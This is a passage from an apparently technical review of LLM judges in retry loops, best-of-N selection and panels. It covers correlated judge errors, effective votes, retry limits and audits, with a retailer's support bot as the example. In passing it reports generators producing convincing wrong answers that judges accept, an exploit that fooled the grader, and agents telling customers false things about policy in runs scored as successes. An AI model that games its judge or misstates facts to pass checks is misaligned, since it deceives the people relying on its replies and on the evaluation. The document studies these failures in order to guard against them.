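To confirm the cause, they took another set of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. The model refused to give 5% of the former capitals it had known when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The loss was hard to see in the usual measures because models trained with random rejections refused to give about as many known answers overall, though their refusals were spread across all kinds of question.

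Graders' preferences about form also carried over. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions as well.

A judge's knowledge did not carry over in the same way. Even when the judge was an answer key, training corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. Yue and Vance got almost the same results without a judge, by rewarding each model for giving the answer that most of its earlier samples agreed on.

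These results come from short factual answers, and a penalty kept the trained models close to their original versions. In two runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy fell by half, so a judge's errors on single answers may have wider effects when training changes a model more.

### Reference standards and the lessons for blind retrying

The studies differ in how well they could tell a real improvement from a judge's mistake.

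| Study | Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Three human graders per essay | Essay quality is subjective |
| Xu | The researcher's own labels | Only 36 clips in the repair loop |
| Park and Choi | Sign-ups by simulated users | Real users may behave differently |
| Wahi, contract suites | Human reviewers' decisions | A software fault reversed some labels |
| Ackermann and colleagues, Wang, Zhou | Exact answers to maths problems | Ignores the quality of the reasoning |
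| Su | Whether the reference answer appears in the response | Misses correct answers in other words |
| Liu and colleagues | Another language model | The exploit fooled it too |
| Yue and Vance | An answer key plus an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The auditor was also one of the judges under study |

Exact answers give the most reliable measurements, but a system that can check them has little need for an LLM judge. For open-ended writing, the alternatives are people, who are slow and often disagree, and other models, which may share the judge's weaknesses. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the numbers looked like a success, and the problem was visible only in the outputs. The audit by Yue and Vance has better support, because human annotators agreed with it on 93% of the items they could settle.

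Findings about how a judge evaluates a given output apply directly to blind retrying. Without a log, Xu's 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of good clips and 19% of failed ones. With a log that reported success, it accepted 100% of good clips and 90% of failed ones. On a request where 30% of attempts are good, the log would lower the precision ceiling from 68% to 32%. Park and Choi's finding applies because more retries cannot help a judge that lacks the information it needs. Su's reformatting test and having the judge commit to its own answer first also apply.

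In a blind loop, the generator never learns from the verdicts, so the relevant false-accept rates are those from the start of training, when Wang's judges accepted 16 to 56% of wrong answers, rather than those measured afterward. Accepted mistakes also don't build up as they did on the sign-up pages, and a judge's rejections on one kind of ticket don't change how the generator handles others. If the retailer's judge rejects every correct reply about business accounts, those tickets go to staff after five failures, and the problem ends when the retailer fixes the judge.

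Best-of-N selection applies less pressure than training but more than a pass/fail loop. Zhou reports that the same pattern of convincing errors appeared without any training when a judge picked the best of many answers to programming and competition maths problems. The generator can therefore already write such errors, and choosing the highest-scoring answer selects them. A pass/fail loop applies less pressure because raising the attempt limit does not change the mix of replies it releases on a given ticket.

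Even if the generator gets no feedback from the judge on individual tickets, the system may still adapt to the judge over months. If staff adjust the generator's prompt whenever the pass rate drops, they are optimizing the prompt by hand against the judge. If the retailer trains its next generator on accepted replies, it has completed the first round in the training table.

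## Panels of judges

The retailer could send every draft to several judges and combine their verdicts. A panel might take a majority vote, average the judges' scores, or release a draft only when every judge accepts it. These rules help when the judges make different mistakes. All three can still let through a shared error, which is a mistake that several judges make on the same draft, and repeated selection favours the drafts that cause shared errors.

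### The case for several judges

The argument for panels dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently. With enough voters, the accuracy approaches certainty. If judges make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine.

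*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to LLM judges when most evaluations relied on one large model such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own outputs, and cost less than a seventh as much.

### Effective votes

How much a panel gains depends on how far its judges' errors coincide. Suppose the errors of J judges all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The average of their scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J. With M independent judges, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

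effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)r).

| Average correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The upper limit is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges, whatever its size.

### Nine judges, then thirty-two

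Kohli measured the correlation for nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

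The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation in which the judges kept their own error rates but made mistakes independently of one another.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
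| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one task, which is within the noise, and lost to it on the other three. It did beat a typical member; the nine judges averaged about 68% on MNLI, some 4 points below the panel. According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues found a benefit because they compared their panel with an average judge. A panel protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but a developer with enough labelled drafts to find out may do better with that judge alone.

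Even a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Ambiguous sentence pairs explain little of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Ten human labels per pair amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

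Newer models and a larger panel make little difference to the number of effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three collections of language questions. By the same formula, the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A similar panel had 1.68 effective votes when it labelled online comments as toxic or not.

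Li and colleagues also compared the split among the judges with the split among people, since a good panel should divide when people do. The 32 models reproduced the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding any number of judges of the same kind would raise those figures by an estimated 6% at most.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Accurate models shared wrong answers more often. On one benchmark, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

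Voting on answers has the same limit as voting on verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What selection does to a panel's errors

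All of these tests used fixed items. In a retry loop or best-of-N, what matters is how much error survives the search.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error on a draft into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual part, because one judge's overrating tends to cancel another's underrating, but it leaves the shared part untouched. At r = 0.4, shared error makes up 40% of each judge's error variance, and the average of J judges has an error with a standard deviation of

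σ√(0.4 + 0.6/J).

With nine judges, the spread is 0.68σ, about 32% less than with one. As more judges are added, it approaches 0.63σ, so no panel size cuts the spread by more than 37%.

The same paper proves a limit on how far best-of-N can overstate quality when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's:

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log N),

where b is the panel's average error on the ticket. It is the same for every draft, so it cannot affect which one wins. For normal errors, v is the variance of the panel's averaged error, and for other errors a somewhat larger number may take its place. The average loss of quality compared with the best candidate cannot exceed 2√(2v log N).

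The search term grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the benefit of a panel also grows slowly as judges are added. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates raises the search term by 58%. Nine judges choosing among 380 candidates have the same limit as one judge choosing among 16.

These limits are also loose. In simulations with normal errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The earlier normal model, in which quality and each judge's error both have a variance of 1, gives expected values instead of limits. For the best of 16 drafts, they are:

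| Panel | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 judges, r = 0.4 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| 9 judges, r = 0.4 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited judges, r = 0.4 | 2.09 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| 9 independent judges | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.19 |

Nine correlated judges cut the overstatement by almost half but raise quality by only 17%. Three judges already raise quality by 12%. A team watching the panel's scores would see them fall from 2.50 to 2.14 even though the replies had improved.

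The proof also covers searches that react to earlier scores, such as revision loops, but only if the judges' errors stay as small after the generator has seen their feedback as they were before. The revision and training experiments give little reason to expect this.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges all score a draft 9 out of 10. The draft may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and contain an invented policy clause that all three mistake for a real one. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish between the cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to a draft's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged.

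Disagreement among judges reflects only the size of their individual errors, most of which averaging removes. The average can therefore be reliable even if the judges often disagree. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share, and they can share one even if they always agree.

Detecting a shared error requires a reference standard from outside the panel. Mistakes in that standard make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If a staff member underrates a good reply, for example, every judge that rated it correctly appears to have overrated it.

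Afrin and Shihab show that two reference standards fix this if the standards' errors are independent. Their method measures the judges' errors against each standard and keeps only the variation that appears in both sets of errors. But two language models may not be good enough to serve as the standards. The rank correlation between the two they tried, which came from different families, was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

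### Requiring every judge to accept

A retailer that fears wrong replies more than delays might release a draft only when all the judges accept it. Take three judges with the earlier rates (t = 0.9 and f = 0.2) and the ticket with p = 0.3, where a single judge has a precision ceiling of 66%. If the judges err independently, all three accept a correct draft with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a wrong one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The ceiling is then

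0.3 × 0.729 / (0.3 × 0.729 + 0.7 × 0.008) = 97.5%.

Now suppose that all the judges accept the same tenth of wrong drafts. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong drafts overall, so it accepts 11% of the rest. The panel accepts 10.1% of wrong drafts instead of 0.8%, and the ceiling is only about 76%. The drafts that every judge accepts make up half of the wrong drafts a single judge accepts and 99% of those the panel accepts.

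Adding more judges would lower the ceiling. If they reject correct drafts independently, the ceiling is 72% with five judges and 62% with nine, both lower than with one. With that many judges, hardly any wrong drafts are left for another judge to catch, but each extra judge may still reject a correct one.

The next table adds a majority vote. Its last column gives the results of a loop with five attempts when a tenth of wrong drafts fool every judge.

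| Rule | Ceiling, independent errors | Ceiling, a tenth fool everyone | Correct / wrong / nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 66% | 66% | 61% / 32% / 7% |
| Majority of three | 80% | 76% | 69% / 22% / 9% |
| All three | 97.5% | 76% | 62% / 20% / 18% |

Requiring unanimity is far better than a majority vote if the judges' errors are independent. With the shared error, the two rules have almost the same ceiling, and a majority vote delivers more correct replies because one mistaken rejection does not block a good draft. Unanimity sends slightly fewer wrong replies within five attempts, but mainly because it sends fewer replies overall.

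Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured unanimity on database queries for an online shop. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests, and the same six then served as judges in all 63 possible panels. A query was correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases.

Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly every correct query, and they accepted a little under 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Results also varied a good deal between panels of the same size, depending on their members. Five of the six models answered almost all requests correctly, so the false-accept rates were estimated from few wrong queries. Ullah and Serwadda did not test a majority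 vote or draw repeated queries until one passed.

### When majority voting lowers precision

A majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely, as it did with near-empty replies. A panel is therefore better than a single judge at rejecting wrong drafts that fool only a few judges, but worse at rejecting those that fool most of them.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for when the harm is greater. Let T<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>1</sub> be the true-accept and false-accept rates of one call, and T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> those of a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the precision ceiling when

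F<sub>k</sub> / F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub> / T<sub>1</sub>,

that is, when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than it multiplies correct ones. A rise in the false-accept rate isn't enough by itself. Suppose 40% of drafts are correct and voting raises the false-accept rate from 47% to 60%. If the true-accept rate stays at 90%, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the true-accept rate rises from 60% to 100%, the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

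Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used released verdicts from eight LLM judges, treated each call as going to a randomly chosen judge, and compared the majority verdict from nine calls with the verdict from a single call.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
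| Average precision ceiling | 72%, unchanged | 57% → 64% |
| Change in success, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

For a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so a majority vote would accept it too. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems and raised it on 86% of the GPQA questions. Yue and Vance saw the same problem in training, where five judges shared a doubt and their majority vote reflected it.

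The extra judge calls behind the gain on GPQA also use money that could pay for more drafts. When a judge call costs as much as writing a draft, always making nine calls gave a success rate 3.8 points below the best split between drafting and judging, and always making one call gave a rate 2.6 points below it. Both figures are averages over a range of budgets.

### Averages, minimums and weights

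When judges return scores, a panel can rank drafts by their mean or minimum score. With a pass mark, the minimum rule is the same as requiring unanimity, because the lowest score passes only if all the others do.

Averaging judges' scores is a poor defence against rare, very large errors. With 100 drafts, selecting with the hypothetical judge that adds a huge bonus to a random 1% of them gives an expected quality of 0.92, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. Averaging three such judges lowers it to 0.12, because a bonus from any one of them is enough for a draft to win. Taking the middle score of the three raises it to 2.43, because two judges would have to overrate the same draft. Taking the lowest score would do at least as well here. A short scale such as 1 to 10 makes these errors less of a danger for prompted judges than for reward models.

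Taking the minimum score has a different weakness. If one judge scores everything two points lower than the others, its score determines nearly every result. Afrin and Shihab therefore use drafts set aside for this purpose to put all scores on a common scale before combining them.

Early work on ensembles, which are groups of trained reward models, tried several of these rules. Afrin and Shihab summarise studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which found that ensembles often reduced the decline in quality that comes from selecting too hard on one reward model's scores. Ensembles did not eliminate the decline, because every member scored some kinds of bad answer too highly.

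Afrin and Shihab then compared all 31 panels that can be formed from five judge models, having each panel choose among up to 32 answers to GSM8K maths problems. Going from one judge to five cut the overstatement by about 0.11, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

No rule for combining the judges' scores was clearly better than the plain mean. With five judges and 32 candidates, selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems and selecting by the minimum for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single judge gave a correct answer for 7.5%.

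The generator was weak, with 360 million parameters and 3% of its answers correct. Always choosing the best of its answers would have solved only 37% of the test problems, so the audit provides little evidence about a generator like the retailer's. Afrin and Shihab also devised a way to use labelled pairs of answers to certify a limit on the error. With 80 pairs the certificate was uninformative, and they estimate that a precise one would take around 100,000.

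Weighting judges by accuracy should help when some are much better than others. Weaver, whose scores gave mixed results in Iyengar's best-of-N comparison, weights 33 open judges and reward models this way. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues designed it to need very few labelled answers (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025).

Weaver first turns every score into an accept or a reject and drops the least reliable judges. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. If two judges err independently, the share of answers that both accept is

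p × t<sub>1</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p) × f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>,

where t<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are one judge's true-accept and false-accept rates and t<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> the other's. Software can count that share without knowing which answers are correct, and a small labelled sample gives an estimate of p. Every pair of judges adds such equations, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit them all best. Bayes' rule then turns the verdicts on each answer into a probability that it is correct.

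The table shows how often each method succeeded with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

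This seems to contradict Kohli, who found that better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, but the two panels were very different. Kohli's nine judges had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so there was little reason to weight one above another. The success rates of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average loses accuracy by counting the bad judges as much as the good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that Weaver's gains shrank as they added judges, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

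Weaver's equations assume that the judges' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. If several judges make the same mistakes, Weaver treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight. For example, if a retailer's judges all applied the same invented refund rule, the retailer could trust them more because they agreed.

Weaver's 72% on GPQA Diamond is also far above the 43% that Iyengar found on a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an older Llama model. The reason for the difference is unclear. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried grouping questions by how many of the sampled answers were correct, then fitting separate weights to each group. A developer cannot group new questions that way, so any part of the reported gain that depends on it would not carry over to them.

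Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. The small model kept more than 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation for judging by 99.97%. It presumably also reproduces the errors the judges share.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Choosing judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine-judge panel had. Li and colleagues found that mixing families helped on some tasks and not on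 others.

Changing the prompt or the sampling does not make the judges much more independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random, the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Saad-Falcon and colleagues got modest gains from asking each judge several times with varied prompts or more random sampling, and larger gains from adding judges.

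Differences from the start of the models' training seem to help a panel more than later ones. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models made a better ensemble when they already differed before learning to score answers. Training copies of one model in slightly different ways helped less.

The most direct method is to choose judges whose mistakes differ. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and tried every replacement of one or two members. On each of the four question sets, at least one replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and raised a measure of error diversity by 25 to 56%. The strongest models had been making similar mistakes, so it helped to replace models ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy with models ranked 15th to 32nd.

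These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same questions. The retailer could apply the method to staff-labelled drafts from its own generator. It would replace one of the two judges whose errors overlap most, then test the new panel on drafts not used to choose it.

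## Retry limits, thresholds and independent audits

The retailer still has to decide how many attempts to allow and how strict the pass mark should be, whatever judge or panel it uses. Both choices depend on how often the generator is right, how the judge errs, and how much worse a wrong reply is than no reply. The retailer can measure the first two on a small labelled sample, called a pilot, but the third is a business decision.

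### What a pilot has to measure

A pilot needs several drafts per ticket. With one draft for each of 1,000 tickets, staff might find that 80% of drafts are correct, but they couldn't tell whether every ticket has an 80% chance or whether most are easy and a few nearly hopeless. The best retry limit is different in the two cases. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, typically uses 8 to 64 drafts per task. With eight drafts for each of 100 past tickets, staff would label 800 drafts, which would take about 27 hours at two minutes each. The judge then reviews the same drafts.

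The judge's error rates also vary with task difficulty, so predictions that use one pair of rates for all tasks can be misleading. On the GPQA science questions with 64 candidates, SPLIT with a single pair of rates predicted that making nine judge calls per answer instead of one would raise success by 10.0 points. The actual gain was 4.8 points. When SPLIT used the verdicts on each pilot question separately, it predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

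A pilot goes out of date when the generator changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not work equally well for all models. In Iyengar's data, forecasts from small pilots of the oldest coding agents badly underestimated what later agents could do.

### Choosing N with stated costs

Suppose the pilot shows that the retailer has two kinds of ticket.

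| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tickets | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a draft is correct | 95% | 20% |
| True-accept rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-accept rate | 40% | 15% |

Averaged across all first drafts, these figures match the retailer's initial measurements of 80% of drafts correct, a 90% true-accept rate and a 20% false-accept rate.

A reply written by staff costs £5. A wrong reply costs £20 in mistaken refunds and complaints, and each attempt costs 5p for drafting and judging. Before attempt costs, a correct automatic reply saves £5 and a wrong one loses £15 compared with sending the ticket to staff. The table covers 1,000 tickets.

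| Attempt | Tickets still open | Correct replies sent | Wrong replies sent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 720 | 40 | £2,950 |
| 2 | 240 | 111 | 19 | £260 |
| 3 | 110 | 28 | 12 | −£44 |
| 4 | 70 | 14 | 8 | −£59 |
| 5 | 48 | 9 | 6 | −£45 |

The best limit is two attempts. Ignoring the 5p, an attempt pays only if more than 75% of its accepted drafts are correct (1 − 5/20). That share is 95% on the first attempt, 85% on the second and 70% on the third. The share falls because hard tickets stay in the loop longest, and after two rejections they make up 89% of the tickets still open.

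Lowering the limit from five attempts to two saves the retailer £148 per 1,000 tickets. The retailer sends 26 fewer wrong replies and 51 fewer correct ones, so staff have to answer another 77 tickets. About 6.6% of the replies sent are still wrong, because a lower limit doesn't stop wrong replies from passing on the first or second attempt.

The £20 cost of a wrong reply can only be a guess, but two attempts remain the best limit if the true cost is anywhere from about £17 to £33.

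### Thresholds and the attempts that remain

If the judge gives scores, the pilot also shows how often drafts with each score are correct. On the last attempt, the retailer should send any draft that is more than 75% likely to be correct. The first draft has to meet a higher standard, because rejecting it gives the ticket another attempt. In the example, a second attempt is worth about £1.08 per open ticket, which raises the threshold for the first draft to about 80%.

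Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where a language model estimated the probability that each fix was right. With one attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a success rate 2.6 points below the best choice, compared with 0.3 points for SPLIT.

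This comparison counts a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, which favours having no check. Suppose the check had stopped half of the wrong fixes, about 34 per 100 bugs. It would then be worth using even with one attempt if the harm from a wrong fix were more than about 22% of the benefit from a correct one.

Iyengar also simulated moving the attempts saved on easy tasks to still-unsolved ones. This raised success by about half a point on competitive programming problems, where the tests rarely accepted wrong programs. The retailer's judge often accepts wrong drafts, and the saved attempts would go mostly to hard tickets, where 40% of accepted drafts are wrong.

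### Evaluators that an agent writes for itself

A wrong rejection does less harm if the system keeps the rejected output as a fallback. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tests a loop of this kind. The agent's own model reads the public rules of a domain, such as airline customer service, and writes one to three judges, which then stay fixed. The judges check both the conversation and the final state of the database. If the first attempt fails, the agent receives feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher.

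With GPT-5.5 as the agent, some strict sets of judges passed only 6 to 64% of tasks, depending on the domain, although 66 to 90% had succeeded. The agent therefore retried 56 to 100% of tasks. With more permissive, calibrated sets, it retried only 20 to 39% of tasks, and success still rose by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. With the strict sets, the change in success ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.1 in single runs, so the advantage of the permissive sets was fewer retries rather than larger gains.

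Calibration used ten labelled tasks per domain, six to choose which judges to keep and how to combine them, and four to check the result. The labels changed the judges in only one of five domains, so they probably explain little of the difference in strictness. Four labels are also a weak test, because a judge that is right 70% of the time would agree with all four about a quarter of the time.

The calibrated judges accepted 13 to 53% of failed attempts, and the agent never retried those. The loop also always submits one of its attempts, even when all of them are wrong, so it doesn't suit a retailer that would rather pass a doubtful ticket to staff.

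### Protecting rare correct answers

In mathematical research, a correct solution may be so rare that rejecting one is the worst mistake a judge can make. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of correct solutions that the judge may reject, and within that cap try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. Experts review everything that passes. For each correct solution they find, the number they have to read is

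1 + (1 − p)f / (pt).

If 2% of candidates are correct, experts without a judge read 50 solutions for each correct one. Nie and colleagues measured judges on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with a cap of 5%. At the rates they found, experts would read about 33 solutions for each correct one with a judge that votes 16 times on each solution, and about 16 with their own method, OSVerify.

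OSVerify is based on the idea that checking a specific error is easier than finding one. The model splits a solution into parts and looks for errors in each. Separate calls then check every suspected error 16 times and decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Across three benchmarks, this left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did under the same cap, or 57% fewer after the researchers trained the error-checking model.

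The researchers chose the threshold for those figures using the test solutions themselves. In a more realistic trial, they set it using 100 other correct solutions and aimed for the same 5% cap. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones, while voting could not reject any solution without risking exceeding the cap. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of wrong solutions.

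The distinction between serious and minor errors affects which papers a check accepts. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. A check that rejected any paper with a mistake would have discarded all 11, even though their main conclusions held after correction.

The method used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution on one benchmark, in addition to the experts' time. With one of the two models tested, 15 to 42% of wrong solutions still reached the experts under the 5% cap. Correct solutions that the method rejects are lost, because nobody reads them.

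### Checks written in code

A few lines of code can check exact rules without an LLM judge, such as whether a cited policy clause exists, whether the order belongs to the customer and whether the refund matches the price paid. The first check would stop the invented clause on every attempt, which no retry limit can do. Someone has to write and maintain each rule, and the code misses anything the rules don't cover.

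In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service and checks results such as the final state of the database. Among the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 27 to 78% contained a hidden violation, such as telling the customer something false about the policy. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged most of these violations, so the range includes its judging errors. Cao and colleagues suggest using code to check fixed rules and an LLM judge for questions of meaning.

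Coded rules can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents that program robots, cites an analysis of failed runs. About a quarter of those runs involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a test that contradicted the instruction. A faulty rule may reject every correct draft for a ticket, so the retailer should first run each rule on the correct drafts from its pilot.

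### Abstaining and escalating

The retailer's loop passes a ticket to staff only after repeated failures, but it could do so earlier, whenever the judge is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to set how confident a judge should be before a system trusts it.

The judges compare two answers. To estimate a judge's confidence, the system shows it examples of several people's preferences, prompts it to judge as each of them would, and averages the results. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low. If no model's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict.

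The researchers set the thresholds with about 500 human labels. They start with the strictest threshold and relax it as long as an upper confidence bound on the share of disagreements with people stays below the chosen limit. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85% agreement, a GPT-4 threshold chosen only to meet the target on the labelled sample went on to meet it in only 54% of trials. With the confidence bound, the cascade of models met the target in 91% of trials and gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

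People have to handle the other 37%, and up to 15% of the verdicts the method gives may still disagree with people's. The full version cost 2.8 times as much in model calls as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison, although a simpler version with slightly lower coverage cost a third less than GPT-4.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples resemble the cases the system will handle. It held in tests on answers from models missing from the labelled sample. The researchers did not test it on drafts that had survived a retry loop, so the retailer should set its threshold using drafts from each attempt number.

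### Auditing accepted replies

The retailer used the pilot to choose its settings, so the pilot results will overstate how well those settings work. An audit measures how well they work on replies that the loop sent. Staff draw a random sample of accepted replies and check them against parcel records and the refund policy.

The auditors need a standard that the loop has never used. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that evaluation by an LLM judge stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate the judge. In a retry loop, the problem arises even if the system learns nothing, because the judge has already accepted every reply in the sample.

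If staff find no errors in 300 randomly chosen replies, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1.0%.

If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 replies would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate at about 1%. Finding three errors would raise that bound to about 2.6%. At five minutes per reply, auditing 300 replies takes 25 hours. Lowering the bound to about 0.5% would require 600 replies with no errors, which would take 50 hours to audit.

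A simple random sample contains few replies from later attempts, which are the most likely to be wrong. With a limit of two attempts, only about 44 of the 300 sampled replies would have passed on the second. The retailer can instead stratify the audit by drawing 150 replies from each attempt, then weight the two error rates by the number of replies sent from each to get the overall rate. In the example, this cuts the standard error for second attempts from 5.3 to 2.9 percentage points and raises the standard error for the overall rate only from 1.4 to 1.6. If more than a quarter of second-attempt replies are wrong, the retailer is losing money on them.

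An audit of accepted replies does not detect good drafts that the judge rejected. Staff who take over a ticket can check for these with little extra work by noting whether any of the rejected drafts was good enough to send. The audit also does not catch errors that the auditors overlook.

### Why tuning on an audit spoils it

Suppose staff find 12 wrong replies among the 300, and the retailer rewrites the judge prompt until the judge rejects all 12. If the retailer scores the same 300 again, the remaining replies contain no known errors, but the 1% bound no longer applies because the new prompt may have fixed only those 12 cases.

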